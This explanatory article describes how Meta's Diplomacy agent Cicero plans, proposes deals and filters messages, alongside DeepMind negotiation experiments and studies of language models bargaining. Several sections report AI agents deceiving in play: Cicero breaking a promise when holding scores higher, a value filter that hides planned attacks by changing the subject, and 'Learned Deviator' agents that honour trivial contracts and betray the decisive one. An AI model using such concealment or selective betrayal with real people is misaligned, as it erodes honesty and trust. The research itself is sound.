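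Cicero therefore runs DiL-piKL separately with each of the other six players. To predict Austria's move, for example, it builds anchor policies for Austria and itself from their conversation, the board and recent orders. It then runs 256 rounds of updates for the two players, drawing a λ and a move for each player in every round. Cicero's λ varies too, because Austria doesn't know how strictly Cicero will follow human habits. A model that ignores messages and needs less compute fills in moves for the other five players, and the value function scores the resulting position.

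The calculation can't cover every possible move. A unit has about 26 valid orders on average, so ten units have over 100 trillion combinations. For each player, Cicero draws 30 candidates from the imitation model and adds 30 that score highly under the model that needs less compute. It then keeps the 35 to which the imitation model assigns the highest probability. The second source may add strong moves that people rarely play.

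Predicting each of the six other players separately misses the deals they make with one another. Brown and colleagues give the example of Germany privately agreeing to support France into either Ruhr or Munich. The choice of province is hidden from Cicero, but its predictions should still match Germany's support to France's move. Predicting the two players separately would pair support for Ruhr with a move to Munich far too often.

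To correct this, Cicero draws 1,000 combinations of moves from its separate predictions and gives each a weight. The weight is the combination's probability under a model that predicts all players together, divided by the product of the same model's probabilities for each player's move. Suppose the model gives France a 50 per cent chance of choosing each of two provinces, Germany a 50 per cent chance of supporting each, and a 90 per cent chance that the two match. Each matching pair then has a probability of 0.45, against 0.25 if the choices were independent, so its weight is 1.8. Each mismatched pair has a weight of 0.05/0.25, or 0.2, so a matching pair counts nine times as much.

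The joint model was initially trained on human games, so this correction reflects how conversations between players like Germany and France typically turn out. It doesn't include what the two actually said, because Cicero never saw their messages to each other.

### Choosing Cicero's own move

With a prediction for everyone else, Cicero submits the move *a* that maximises

*u*(*a*, π₋ᵢ) + λ log τ(*a*), with λ = 0.003.

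The first term is the move's expected score against the predicted moves of the other players. The second favours moves that the imitation model predicts for Cicero given its conversations. This λ is near the bottom of the range that Cicero uses for other players. Cicero therefore models people as fairly strongly influenced by habit and by what they have said, but its own moves can depart further from both. Diplodocus made the same distinction between its own moves and those of other players.

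Suppose that in the border example Cicero has promised to withdraw, so the imitation model gives withdrawing a probability of 0.9 and holding 0.1. The second term then favours withdrawing by 0.003 × log 9, or about 0.007. With "keep" at 0.30, holding is ahead by 0.020, so Cicero holds and breaks its promise. Consistency with the conversation decides the move only when the options are worth about the same, which may happen often in quiet positions.

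The small λ also protects Cicero against the false thanks from Russia. If Norway had a probability of 10 per cent after that message and Belgium had 85 per cent, the penalty for going to Norway would be about 0.006, so Cicero would still go there if the move were worth over 0.006 more than Belgium. Brown and colleagues slightly overstate the benefit when they say that planning eliminates the weakness. A false message can still change Cicero's choice when two moves are nearly equal in value, and it also affects the anchor that Cicero uses to predict the sender's moves.

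### Three replies from England

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the whole process with one position and three possible replies. Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, and both would do better to stop. Cicero has just offered a truce so that England can attack Russia while it deals with Italy itself.

In the first version, England agrees to leave the English Channel if Cicero's fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. Cicero now gives an 85 per cent probability that England will withdraw to the North Sea. Cicero moves its fleet back as agreed and starts to move its armies away from the coast.

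England refuses in the second version, saying that Cicero has fought it all game and can't be trusted. Cicero estimates a chance of about 90 per cent that England will attack. It keeps its armies on the coast and uses the fleet to attack Edinburgh.

The third reply is a trap. England again agrees to leave the Channel, but only if Cicero moves its armies from Kiel to Munich and from Holland to Belgium. An imitation agent might well comply, since people often go along with such a friendly acceptance. Cicero's planner rejects these army moves because giving up Kiel and Holland would leave Cicero too exposed. Cicero moves the fleet back to the North Atlantic but leaves its armies where they can defend the coast.

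The first two versions differ mainly because the replies change the anchor. In the third, the value function outweighs the anchor. A single example chosen by Cicero's designers doesn't show how often the planner gets this right.

There is some evidence from real games that talk improved Cicero's moves. Brown and colleagues calculated the orders Cicero would have given in its league games at the start of each turn, before any messages. They counted how often Cicero and another player would have matched a supporting order to the move it was meant to support. There were 2.1 such matches per game with the early orders and 2.6 with the final orders. The human players in those games averaged 3.5, and Diplodocus, which ignores messages, would have averaged 1.6.

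### Learning what positions are worth

The planner depends heavily on its value function. Training one on human games alone works poorly, because Cicero's designers had only about 100,000 final results. A final result is also a very noisy measure of a mid-game position's value, since a player can lose from a winning position or recover from a losing one. Self-play can supply as many games as the computers can run, but the agent may develop habits that no human shares.

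*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a Meta program that started training with no human data. On each turn of its training games, one neural network proposed candidate moves, and a second estimated the value of the positions they led to. The program calculated an approximate equilibrium among the candidates and trained both networks towards the result. It also tried small local changes to good moves, because random orders are almost never useful.

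DORA became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but struggled in games with more players. An agent trained on human data did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but DORA also underperformed when it played alone against six human-trained agents. Each agent apparently played well only among similar agents. Jacob and colleagues later found that DORA's preferred orders matched those of human players only 29.1 per cent of the time.

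Diplodocus kept most of DORA's training method but replaced the equilibrium calculation with DiL-piKL, using a fixed human imitation policy as the anchor. The researchers then ran a tournament of 200 no-press games, each with one agent and six people. In total, 62 people took part. The researchers entered two versions of Diplodocus, "High" and "Low", which differed in how closely the players in training stuck to the anchor. They also entered DORA and BRBot, an agent trained to exploit a pure imitation model of humans. The table ranks the agents among the 43 participants who played at least five games, using Elo ratings, which account for the strength of opponents.

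| Agent | Average score | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best humans, as its designers acknowledge. Its lead over BRBot was clearer in games among agents, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29 and 28 per cent and BRBot scored 18. Three expert players also reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, but they disagreed about which one. One expert called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak", though they had seen different games.

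Players in full-press games coordinate by talking, but generating conversations for every game used to train Cicero would have required an enormous amount of computation. Its designers avoided this by relying on the moves, which already show the effects of talk. For example, when Germany and France have made a deal, Germany's support tends to match France's attack. A model that predicts all seven players' orders together can learn such patterns from the board and recent moves alone.

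The designers used this joint model as a shared anchor for all players in self-play, a method they called Correlated and Shared piKL, or CoShar piKL. It multiplies the anchor's probability for each combination of moves by exp(Σ *Q*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ)/λ), where the sum runs over all seven players. The result still favors combinations that people often coordinate on, but makes those that are bad for the players involved less likely.

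The full calculation is impractical because 35 candidate moves for each of seven players give more than 60 billion combinations. Cicero's training used an approximation that needed less computation. On each turn, it sampled combinations, reweighted them much as Cicero does when it plays, and moved the joint policy slightly towards the result. It also trained the value function to predict the expected score one turn later under that policy. It then drew a combination of moves, played it and repeated the process from the new position. As with Diplodocus, the anchor never changed.

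Brown and colleagues tested Cicero's value function in an agent that played six imitation agents whose moves were coordinated. The agent scored 55 per cent with this value function and 47 per cent with one trained in the Diplodocus way. Among agents that acted independently, it scored 22 per cent with Cicero's value function and 26 per cent with the other. The difference makes sense because a value function designed for coordinated play will misjudge positions when players don't coordinate. When the researchers gave the complete Cicero a value function trained only on human games, its score against six imitation agents fell from 32.0 to 25.8 per cent.

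Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) later found a way to learn piKL's choices with much less training data. In *DipLLM*, they trained a language model to choose orders one unit at a time, given the orders it had already chosen. They used piKL to score moves from games played by an older agent, then trained the model to favour moves in proportion to those scores. In no-press games among several agents, none of which planned ahead during play, DipLLM averaged 23.0 per cent and Cicero 20.8. DipLLM used about 1.5 per cent as much training data, by a rough estimate from computing time. It also won more than its share of games against six copies of Cicero that did plan ahead. But Cicero was trained for games in which players coordinate by talking, and DipLLM neither reads nor writes messages, so we can learn little from the comparison about how to use what other players say.

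### Lies and lasting relationships

According to Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero's planner uses the anchor to predict what people usually do after a given kind of message, and the value function to judge whether this particular player would gain by doing something else. The planner has no separate check for whether a message is a lie, although Cicero's designers did use a lie score to clean the data for labelling intents.

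This works best when the lie is obvious from the board. If attacking would clearly benefit a player, piKL predicts an attack, whatever the player has promised. If keeping the promise looks about as good as breaking it, piKL largely follows the anchor and will miss a lie from a player who resembles an honest one. Cicero may also mistake a loyal ally for a threat when that ally has a tempting chance to attack, even if the ally has kept every promise so far. The anchor takes in earlier messages and recent orders, so a record of loyalty or betrayal may shift its prediction, but the planner keeps no separate estimate of how far to trust each player.

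The plan also covers only the current turn. For later turns, Cicero relies on a value function that uses the board and recent moves but no messages. Two positions with the same units and recent moves therefore get the same value, even if an ally is furious in one and content in the other. If Italy supports Austria now in return for help next year, Cicero accounts for the promised help only to the extent that players in similar positions tend to help each other anyway.

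The experts who reviewed the no-press agents noticed related problems. One said that DORA did not seem to allow for vindictiveness and repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. The same expert liked that Diplodocus-Low would work with other players, but complained that it seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, sometimes before it had benefited from them.

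## Choosing what to propose, then writing and checking the message

Once the planner has run, Cicero has one move for itself and a probability for each move the other players might make, but it still has to decide what to talk about. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which England asks France whether they should "bounce" in the English Channel, meaning both try to move there so that neither gets in. France refuses because it needs to move to the Mid-Atlantic Ocean to guard against Italy. The planner runs again with this reply in the conversation. The new intent moves England's fleet from London to the North Sea and France's from Brest to the Mid-Atlantic, and the language model writes, "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then."

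Cicero normally replans like this after every message, but in fast games it saves time by reusing the same intent for several messages in a row if nobody has replied.

### Which moves go into the intent

Cicero's part of the intent is the move it currently plans to submit. The planner supplies only one such move so that Cicero doesn't talk about one plan and carry out another.

The recipient's part takes more work, because Cicero wants a move that helps it and that the recipient might actually make. For each of the recipient's possible moves, the planner estimates Cicero's score if the recipient makes that move and Cicero sticks to its own plan. Cicero also consults an imitation intent model, which predicts the moves that a person would be likely to talk about next in the same conversation. Brown and colleagues count a move *a* as likely enough to propose if

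π(*a*) ≥ 0.1 × max π,

which means that its probability is at least a tenth of the most likely move's. A move has to pass this test under both the planner's policy and the imitation intent model. Cicero then proposes whichever of the remaining moves is worth most to Cicero.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Recipient's move | Planner's probability | Imitation intent model's probability | Value to Cicero |
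|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Move D would be best for Cicero. Perhaps it has the recipient abandon a supply centre next to Cicero's army. People occasionally ask for such things, so D passes the 0.045 cut-off under the imitation intent model. But it falls short of the planner's cut-off of 0.05, so Cicero proposes A, the best of the other three moves.

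The planner takes the recipient's interests into account, so Cicero can propose a good move that the recipient may not have considered. The imitation intent model keeps the proposal close to what people discuss in such conversations, which is also what the language model has learned to write about. If people in this position almost never mentioned A, and the imitation intent model gave it a probability of only 0.02, Cicero would propose C, which is worth slightly more to Cicero than B even though the recipient is less likely to play it.

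When no move passes both tests, Cicero uses the imitation intent model's most likely move. To improve the chance that the list includes a suitable move, Cicero also draws one move from that model for each side before planning starts.

The rule is crude because it ignores a move's probability once the move passes the cut-off. If the planner gave D a probability of 0.06 instead of 0.03, Cicero would ask for D, even though the recipient would probably refuse. The rule also doesn't estimate how much a request would change the recipient's mind. Cicero estimates a message's effect only after the language model has written it.

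Cicero takes the next turn's moves in an intent directly from the imitation intent model, given the moves already chosen for the current turn. Brown and colleagues thought optimising later moves wasn't worth the time when the position could change so much.

### Speaking from the real plan

A player who wants help has good reason to describe its real plan, since an ally can only support a move it knows about. Telling the truth can also reassure other players. In the No Priors podcast interview *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans*, Noam Brown, one of Cicero's designers, recalls a player who was nervous about Cicero's units near the border. Cicero planned to go the other way and told the player so, adding, "You have my word."

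In *Strategic Games*, a recorded Stanford lecture, Brown gives another reason why Cicero's designers always gave the language model the real plan. The best players lie occasionally, but they have to weigh what they gain on the board against the loss of a partner's trust. Cicero's value function ignores messages, so it would count a supply centre won by lying but not the trust lost. Brown says a value function that included dialogue was possible, but would have needed far more data and made everything more expensive.

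Basing messages on Cicero's real plan is risky because that plan may be to attack the recipient. The language model receives all of Cicero's orders, with no marker for those it should not reveal. In early testing, Cicero, playing England, told France of its hostile intentions and added, "You must be wiped from the board. Please provide a croissant."

Bakhtin and colleagues also note that people rarely announce an attack honestly, so hostile intents are rare in the training messages. The intent labels probably made this worse, because the designers wanted them to record what a message proposed, even if its sender secretly planned an attack. The language model therefore had few examples from which to learn how a person with hostile plans makes friendly conversation.

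Even a message based on Cicero's real plan can be false by the time the orders go in. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, another of the designers, as saying that Cicero's messages correspond to the actions it currently plans, and that those plans can change with the next message. In the league games, a separate computer handled the conversation with each of the six other players, and another updated the orders. A new message from Germany did not interrupt a message that Cicero was already preparing for France, so the plan behind that message could be slightly out of date. How often Cicero's messages matched its final moves is disputed.

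### Deciding whether to write

Before writing a message, Cicero decides whether one is worth sending. A player who stays silent will gain few allies, but Brown and colleagues found that writing too often is also risky. Long exchanges can become unlike anything in the training data and turn into nonsense, and an unnatural rhythm of messages might reveal that the player is a program.

The scheduler is a model trained to predict whether a human player would write to a given person and, if so, how long the player would wait first. Its designers used only the prediction of whether to write, because the website's records did not show when each turn began or ended, and the model often scheduled messages too close to the deadline or after it. Cicero instead waited 15 seconds, or longer if it needed more time to plan and write the message. When someone wrote to Cicero, it replied unless the scheduler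 estimated at least a 75 per cent chance that the conversation was over. This rule agreed with human judgement in 92 per cent of 59 test cases.

A scheduler that imitated the average player would still have sent too few messages, because the top 5 per cent of players by rating sent almost 2.5 times as many per turn as the average. The scheduler also had no access to Cicero's intents, so it could fail to send a message when a plan needed another player's help. The designers therefore added two rules. In the first two game years, Cicero tried to write to every player at the start of each turn. After that, it tried to write to any player with whom its plan involved support, a convoy or a joint attack on a common opponent.

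### Turning the intent into English

The language model receives the intent as text, along with the board, recent orders and Cicero's conversations with all six players. It has 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Its training data also included each player's rating, grouped into five bands. During play, the designers set the rating to the top band so that the model would write like a stronger player.

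Opening messages were a particular problem because there was no earlier conversation to set the style. The designers had experts write good opening messages and put two of them into the record as if Cicero had already sent them to other players. The language model then tended to match their style. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, people preferred the message written this way 73 per cent of the time.

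Bakhtin and colleagues show how the intent changes what the model writes by giving it three different plans for the same position. In one plan, Cicero, playing England, moves an army by sea to Belgium with French and German support, and it writes to France, "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" ("Edi" is Edinburgh.) In another, it supports a French attack on Belgium and sends its own army to Norway. It then offers France support into Belgium and adds that otherwise it will probably "poke" Holland.

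The remaining plan also sends the army to Norway, but moves against Russia in the Barents Sea as well. Cicero tells Germany about both moves, but asks Russia only whether an army in Norway would be a problem. The question contains no false statement, but it omits the move Russia would most want to know about. Russia gets the same question under the plan in which Cicero supports France, so it couldn't tell from the message which plan Cicero had.

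### How much the intents improved the messages

To measure the effect of intents, the designers compared Cicero's language model with two simpler versions. One saw the conversation and the game state but no intents, and the other saw only the conversation. Two expert Diplomacy players judged messages from each model in 126 positions. They marked whether each message fitted the board, whether it fitted the agent's planned moves, and whether it was notably good compared with what an average person would write.

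| Language model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| With game state | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| With game state and intents | 87% | 93% | 37% |

With only the conversation to go on, a model that has never seen the plan still writes messages that fit it 76 per cent of the time, because many messages commit the sender to nothing in particular and some plans are easy to guess. The failures are more informative. Out of 126 messages, 30 didn't fit the plan when the model had the conversation alone, 21 when it also had the game state, and 9 when it had intents as well.

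That last drop is larger than chance would easily produce. The other gains from intents are less certain. With intents, only four more messages were consistent with the board, which the model without intents could already see, and ten more were high quality.

Both raters had co-written the paper, but they didn't know which model had written each message. They chose positions they found interesting, so the results might differ in ordinary ones. The figures also describe messages before any filtering. Even with intents, about one message in eight didn't fit the board. Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game, so without further checks about 16 of them would not have fit, if ordinary positions were equally difficult.

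### Filtering out nonsense

Cicero checks its candidate messages with 16 classifiers, each trained to tell real human messages from corrupted ones. The training required many corrupted messages, so the designers made their own. They swapped the names of countries and provinces, so "Move to Paris this turn" might become "Move to Picardy this turn". They deleted one to three earlier messages from a conversation so that the next reply no longer made sense. They also blanked out half the words in real messages and had another model fill the gaps without seeing the board or the conversation. The results were often fluent but factually wrong, much like the language model's own mistakes.

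Some classifiers targeted known weaknesses of the language model. It was bad at explaining its reasons, for example, so the designers generated poor endings for openings such as "I moved to the English Channel because" as training examples. It also often miscounted territories or armies by one or two, so they trained one classifier on messages with altered numbers.

Cicero rejects a message if any of the 16 classifiers rates it above that classifier's threshold. The designers set the thresholds using 1,448 messages from Cicero's development games, 348 of which experts had marked as nonsense. The chosen settings caught 90 per cent of the nonsense but rejected 63 per cent of all messages, which means they also rejected about 600 of the 1,100 sensible ones. This loss is acceptable because the language model can always write another message. Nonsense made up 24 per cent of the messages before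 filtering and about 6 per cent of those that passed.

The classifiers caught 83 per cent of the nonsense in a separate set of 362 messages. In the league games, they rejected 53 per cent of the messages they checked, while the strictest classifier rejected about 20 per cent on its own.

A filter this strict might approve only short messages like "ok", which are rarely wrong. The designers checked for this and found that the median message length fell by 7.3 per cent, or by only 1.7 per cent among messages of at least 30 characters. They had also tried rejecting messages that contained any word to which the language model gave a low probability, but the remaining messages were shorter and had fewer references to particular places, powers and units.

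Simpler rules dealt with other problems. Cicero didn't repeat itself word for word within a turn or send two very short messages in a row to the same player, because dull messages tend to lead to more of them. It also avoided about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", which people use often but which led the language model to invent facts about its life. Ordinary abuse filters were no use in a game where players normally say things like "Let's attack France", so the designers compiled their own list. In a sample of 1,330 unfiltered messages, these rules rejected about 15 per cent, mostly for being too short. Only four contained offensive or rude language.

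Some contradictions still got through. In a test game, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army from Apulia to Venice, and Italy agreed. Later in the same conversation, Cicero wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice". Italy, played by one of the paper's authors, replied that Cicero had suggested the move.

The nonsense filters' effect on Cicero's results is unclear. In simulated games against six imitation agents, removing the filters raised its score from 32.0 to 35.8 per cent, probably because more messages reached opponents that sheer volume can sway. Human players would presumably be less forgiving of nonsense.

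### Checking the message against the plan

A message can make sense and still contradict Cicero's plan. To catch these cases, Cicero uses a model that predicts a player's orders from the conversation. It calculates the probability of its own planned move with and without the message, and rejects the message if including it lowers that probability by more than 0.005. For example, if Cicero plans to attack Belgium, a message promising to leave Belgium alone should lower the probability of the attack enough to be rejected.

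This check covers only Cicero's own move for the current turn, so it may miss a message that asks the recipient for the wrong move or makes a false promise about next year.

The designers tested the check on 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero had played against people. Only 20 of these messages contradicted their intents. The check caught 13 of them (65 per cent) and missed seven. It also rejected about 240 other messages, so only about one rejected message in twenty was a real contradiction. The 65 per cent figure is rough because it is based on only 20 examples.

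The false alarms may have done little harm. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five games between copies of Cicero agreed that most of the rejected messages weren't clear contradictions, but described them as bad dialogue or "generic waffle". The expert also found no case where a blocked contradiction would have helped Cicero. In the league games, the check rejected 19 per cent of the messages it screened.

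### Holding back damaging information

The plan check doesn't stop Cicero from announcing an attack, because an announcement makes the planned move look more likely and so passes easily. The designers added the value filter to address this.

The language model writes eight candidate messages. Cicero adds each one to the conversation and uses the imitation model to predict the recipient's likely response. It runs piKL again from that prediction, then calculates the expected score of its planned move against the recipient's new policy. In this calculation, the recipient knows what Cicero has told it but not what Cicero plans to do.

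A single model trained to predict the score directly from a message might fail to distinguish messages that cause good results from messages that merely accompany them, as the imitation model did with the false thanks. Brown and colleagues therefore used a longer method, in which piKL predicts the recipient's response. A request for an obviously bad move then gains Cicero little, because piKL predicts that the recipient will probably refuse.

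The filter acts only when the best and worst candidate messages differ enough in expected score, either by at least 0.007, about a twentieth of the average, or by a factor of at least 1.1. The designers chose these limits so that the filter would apply about 15 per cent of the time. When it does, Cicero discards the three lowest-scoring messages and picks at random from the other five. The designers mainly wanted to prevent serious blunders, and always taking the top message would have relied too much on small differences between rough estimates.

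In an invented example, Cicero plays England and plans to attack Belgium, which France holds. The attack is worth 0.20 if France leaves Belgium unguarded and 0.12 if France defends it, so a message that leads France to defend with probability *p* is worth 0.20 − 0.08*p*.

| Candidate messages | Chance that France defends | Value to Cicero | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five messages about Italy | 0.30 | 0.176 | Kept |
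| A question about Belgium | 0.50 | 0.160 | Dropped |
| A complaint about French fleets | 0.60 | 0.152 | Dropped |
| An announcement of the attack | 0.90 | 0.128 | Dropped |

The gap between best and worst is 0.048, well over the limit, so Cicero drops the last three messages. It writes to France about Italy instead, hiding its attack without saying anything false.

If one of the five messages about Italy had instead been a promise to stay out of Belgium, and had cut the chance of a French defence to 0.10, its value would have been 0.192. That is the highest of all, so the value filter would have kept it, and only the plan check could have blocked the lie. When both work as intended, the plan check removes messages that deny the plan and the value filter removes those that reveal it, so Cicero can only make vague remarks or talk about something else. But the plan check missed about a third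 of the contradictions in its own test, so some denials could still get through.

Brown said in the Stanford lecture that this was roughly the aim. When Cicero was about to attack somebody, the designers wanted it to send a blander message or none at all rather than lie outright. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *AI vs Humans in Poker and Games of Strategic Negotiation*, Brown described comparing a message with the option of not sending it, which would let Cicero stay silent when talking would do more harm than good. The published rule, however, compares the eight messages only with one another and always keeps five, so only the other filters or the scheduler can keep Cicero silent.

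The designers tested the filter by showing Diplomacy experts pairs of messages, one it had kept and one it had dropped, from 127 situations. When the experts had a preference, they chose the kept message 62 per cent of the time and the dropped one 38 per cent.

Vice's *Meta's board gaming AI learned not to lie* reports that Cicero would not warn a neighbour that it was about to move most of its troops to their border. Andrew Goff, an expert player who worked on the project, said it would answer honestly if asked. But the published filters contain no exception for direct questions. The value filter tends to remove messages like a truthful "yes" to "Are you attacking me?", so Cicero might well have changed the subject.

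## Making agreements that players will keep

Cicero's filters are meant to stop it from promising one move and making another, but nothing in the game forces its partners to keep their promises. It is also hard to establish exactly what a player has promised in English. At DeepMind, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by returning to formal proposals, much like those of Diplomat and the DAIDE programs. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, they gave no-press Diplomacy agents a way to agree on moves, then tested what happened when some agents broke those agreements.

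The agents had learned to imitate human games, then improved by playing and shifting towards whatever won. The researchers froze the resulting policy and value function before adding negotiation. Silent and negotiating agents were therefore equally skilled at choosing moves, so any difference in their results came from the agreements.

### What a contract restricts

A contract between players *i* and *j* is a pair of sets, (*R*ᵢ, *R*ⱼ), containing the moves each player may still make next turn. It lasts one turn, and any move outside a player's set is a breach. In one of the paper's examples, Red may not move from Ruhr to Burgundy and must move from Piedmont to Marseilles, while Green must move from Brest to Gascony. To follow a contract, an agent sets the probability of every forbidden move to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

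Kramár and colleagues tried two sets of negotiating rules. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract is peace, which takes effect when both players offer it. Peace forbids attacks on the other player's units and supply centres, much as it did for the DAIDE program Albert, and also forbids staying in a supply centre that the other player owns. An agent simulates the next turn with and without these restrictions, and offers peace if they raise its average chance of winning.

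Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract fixes every order for both players. Each player may offer one contract to each of the others, then picks one from all those it has made or received. Two players have a deal only if they pick the same contract, so a greedy offer is likely to lose to a rival's better one.

### How the agents choose a deal

To find offers that the other side might pick, the agents use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule from game theory. Suppose two players would have winning chances of *d*₁⁰ and *d*₂⁰ without a deal, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ under a particular contract. The contract's score is

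max(0, *d*₁ − *d*₁⁰) × max(0, *d*₂ − *d*₂⁰).

The score is zero unless both players gain, and multiplying the gains favours contracts that share them roughly evenly. In a made-up example, France has a 15 per cent chance of winning without a deal and England has 10 per cent. The last column shows the scores if England could instead reach 12.5 per cent through a deal with Germany.

| Contract | France's chance | England's chance | Score | Score if England has the German offer |
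|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | 11% | 7 × 1 = 7 | 0 |
| B | 19% | 13% | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 |
| C | 16% | 15% | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 2.5 = 2.5 |
| D | 25% | 9% | 0 | 0 |

Contract B is the best choice at first, although A has the larger total gain. Germany's offer makes C the best choice, because France has to give England more to compete. Cicero's rule for choosing proposals has no term for the other player's gain.

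There are too many possible contracts to score them all, so each agent samples moves for both sides from its policy, keeps those that look good for the pair, and scores every combination by simulating the other players' moves. It also has to estimate what each player could get elsewhere. It starts with the values the two sides would expect if they made their own best moves, then repeatedly works out which deals every pair of players would prefer and updates the no-deal values to match. It updates them gradually so that the predicted partnerships don't flip back and forth.

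Kramár and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each mix of negotiating and silent agents. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 56 per cent more often with peace contracts. A Propose-Choose contract specifies a full set of orders, so two players can combine their units against another player, while a peace contract only stops them from attacking each other. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators. At a ratio of 2.49, six negotiators would each win about 16 per cent of games and a lone silent agent about 6 per cent, assuming every game has a winner.

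### What happens when contracts stop binding

These negotiators could not break a contract. The researchers next added agents that signed the same deals but were free to ignore them, as Diplomacy's rules allow. A Simple Deviator chooses its move as if it had never signed anything. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, and breaks it whenever its best move overall looks even slightly better than its best permitted move.

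Simple Deviators clearly beat the honest negotiators, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as the honest agents did. The honest agents were easy to exploit because they would sign a new contract with a player that had betrayed them the turn before. A human would probably stop signing contracts with that player after one or two betrayals.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences that last until the end of the game. A Binary Negotiator stops making deals with any agent that breaks a contract with it. This considerably reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it, but they could still keep an advantage when few of the other players were Binary Negotiators.

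A Sanctioning Agent also tries to lower the deviator's chance of winning. It chooses the move that maximises *V*ᵢ − α*V*ⱼ, where *V*ᵢ is its own estimated chance of winning and *V*ⱼ is the deviator's. The researchers set α to 1, which gives equal weight to raising the agent's chance and lowering the deviator's. Suppose one move gives the agent a 20 per cent chance and the deviator 25 per cent, while another gives them 18 and 15 per cent. The agent picks the second move, giving up two percentage points to reduce the deviator's chance by ten. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents.

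### Deviators that adapt to punishment

Constant betrayal is a poor strategy against players who hold grudges, so the researchers also built a Learned Deviator, which behaves honestly until it finds a good moment to break a contract. It tracks the immediate gain from breaking the contract and the threat of retaliation. It measures that threat as the smaller of its strongest contract partner's chance of winning and the combined chance of all the remaining opponents. The threat is therefore low when the partner is too weak to do much damage, or when the partner is the only serious rival left and would have attacked anyway.

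The Learned Deviator breaks its agreements when the gain from doing so is above one threshold and the danger is below another. Kramár and colleagues tested many pairs of thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents and kept the best pair.

| | Peace contracts | Full sets of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Learned Deviator's advantage in win rate | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Contracts it honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of its first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
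| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |

An advantage of 1.7 per cent means winning about 14.5 per cent of games when each opponent wins about 14.3 per cent. The researchers ran over 40,000 games for each pair of thresholds. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is up to 3 per cent, so the advantage may not be real. The agent won just over half of the games in which it broke a contract, but it was probably already doing well when it chose to break one.

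The share of contracts honoured makes the agent look more trustworthy than it is. The agent can honour dozens of unimportant contracts in a game and break only the one that decides the outcome. Kramár and colleagues point out that human Diplomacy players do much the same.

Punishing also puts the Sanctioning Agent that does it at a disadvantage, while everyone else benefits. An agent that kept learning might leave the punishing to others, or start breaking contracts too. The researchers examined these possibilities and found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium. Bachrach and Kramár (2022) suggest in a companion article, *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, that players might also need to meet over several games or have a reputation system.

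### One-sentence messages between language models

Language models can negotiate without a formal protocol, and researchers have begun to test whether talk alone helps them cooperate. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of models play ten rounds of a simple game with two moves. In half of the pairings, each player wrote a non-binding one-sentence message before every round and saw the other's message before moving.

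The study used four small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen, Falcon, Granite and Gemma. They played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt, in which players do best if both cooperate. Each game came in six settings, such as business or international relations. The study ran 100 pairs in each condition, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

Lorè and colleagues mainly measured how often a player changed its move from one round to the next. Messages cut this rate from 63.8 per cent to 18.9 per cent. The reduction was statistically significant in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting. In five others, all with social or team settings, messages made players change moves more often.

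Cooperation also increased, which steady play alone does not guarantee, since a steady player could defect every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 42.2 to 72.3 per cent. The average payoff rose from 2.34 to 2.74 points, compared with 3 points for mutual cooperation.

Much of the drop in switching came from Qwen and Granite players, most of whom changed their move every round when they played without messages, often in step with their partner. Messages cut switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but by only 15 in Gemma and 8 in Falcon.

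Some of the effect may have little to do with agreement. The researchers replayed decisions from the games, changing the text that came before them, and calculated how likely the model was to switch. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the probability of switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message, while four irrelevant sentences, including "Grass is green", lowered it by 7.4 points. For Falcon, the irrelevant sentences lowered it about as much as the real message did. The researchers also did not check whether players did what their messages proposed, so the study can't show that they kept promises.

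### Apologies followed by defection

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, studied what models do after cooperation breaks down. They told two copies of the same model that they were playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and how the last round had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, in no more than 30 words, and gave a reason. Both then saw these choices and made one more move. The researchers collected 8,640 such records using GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

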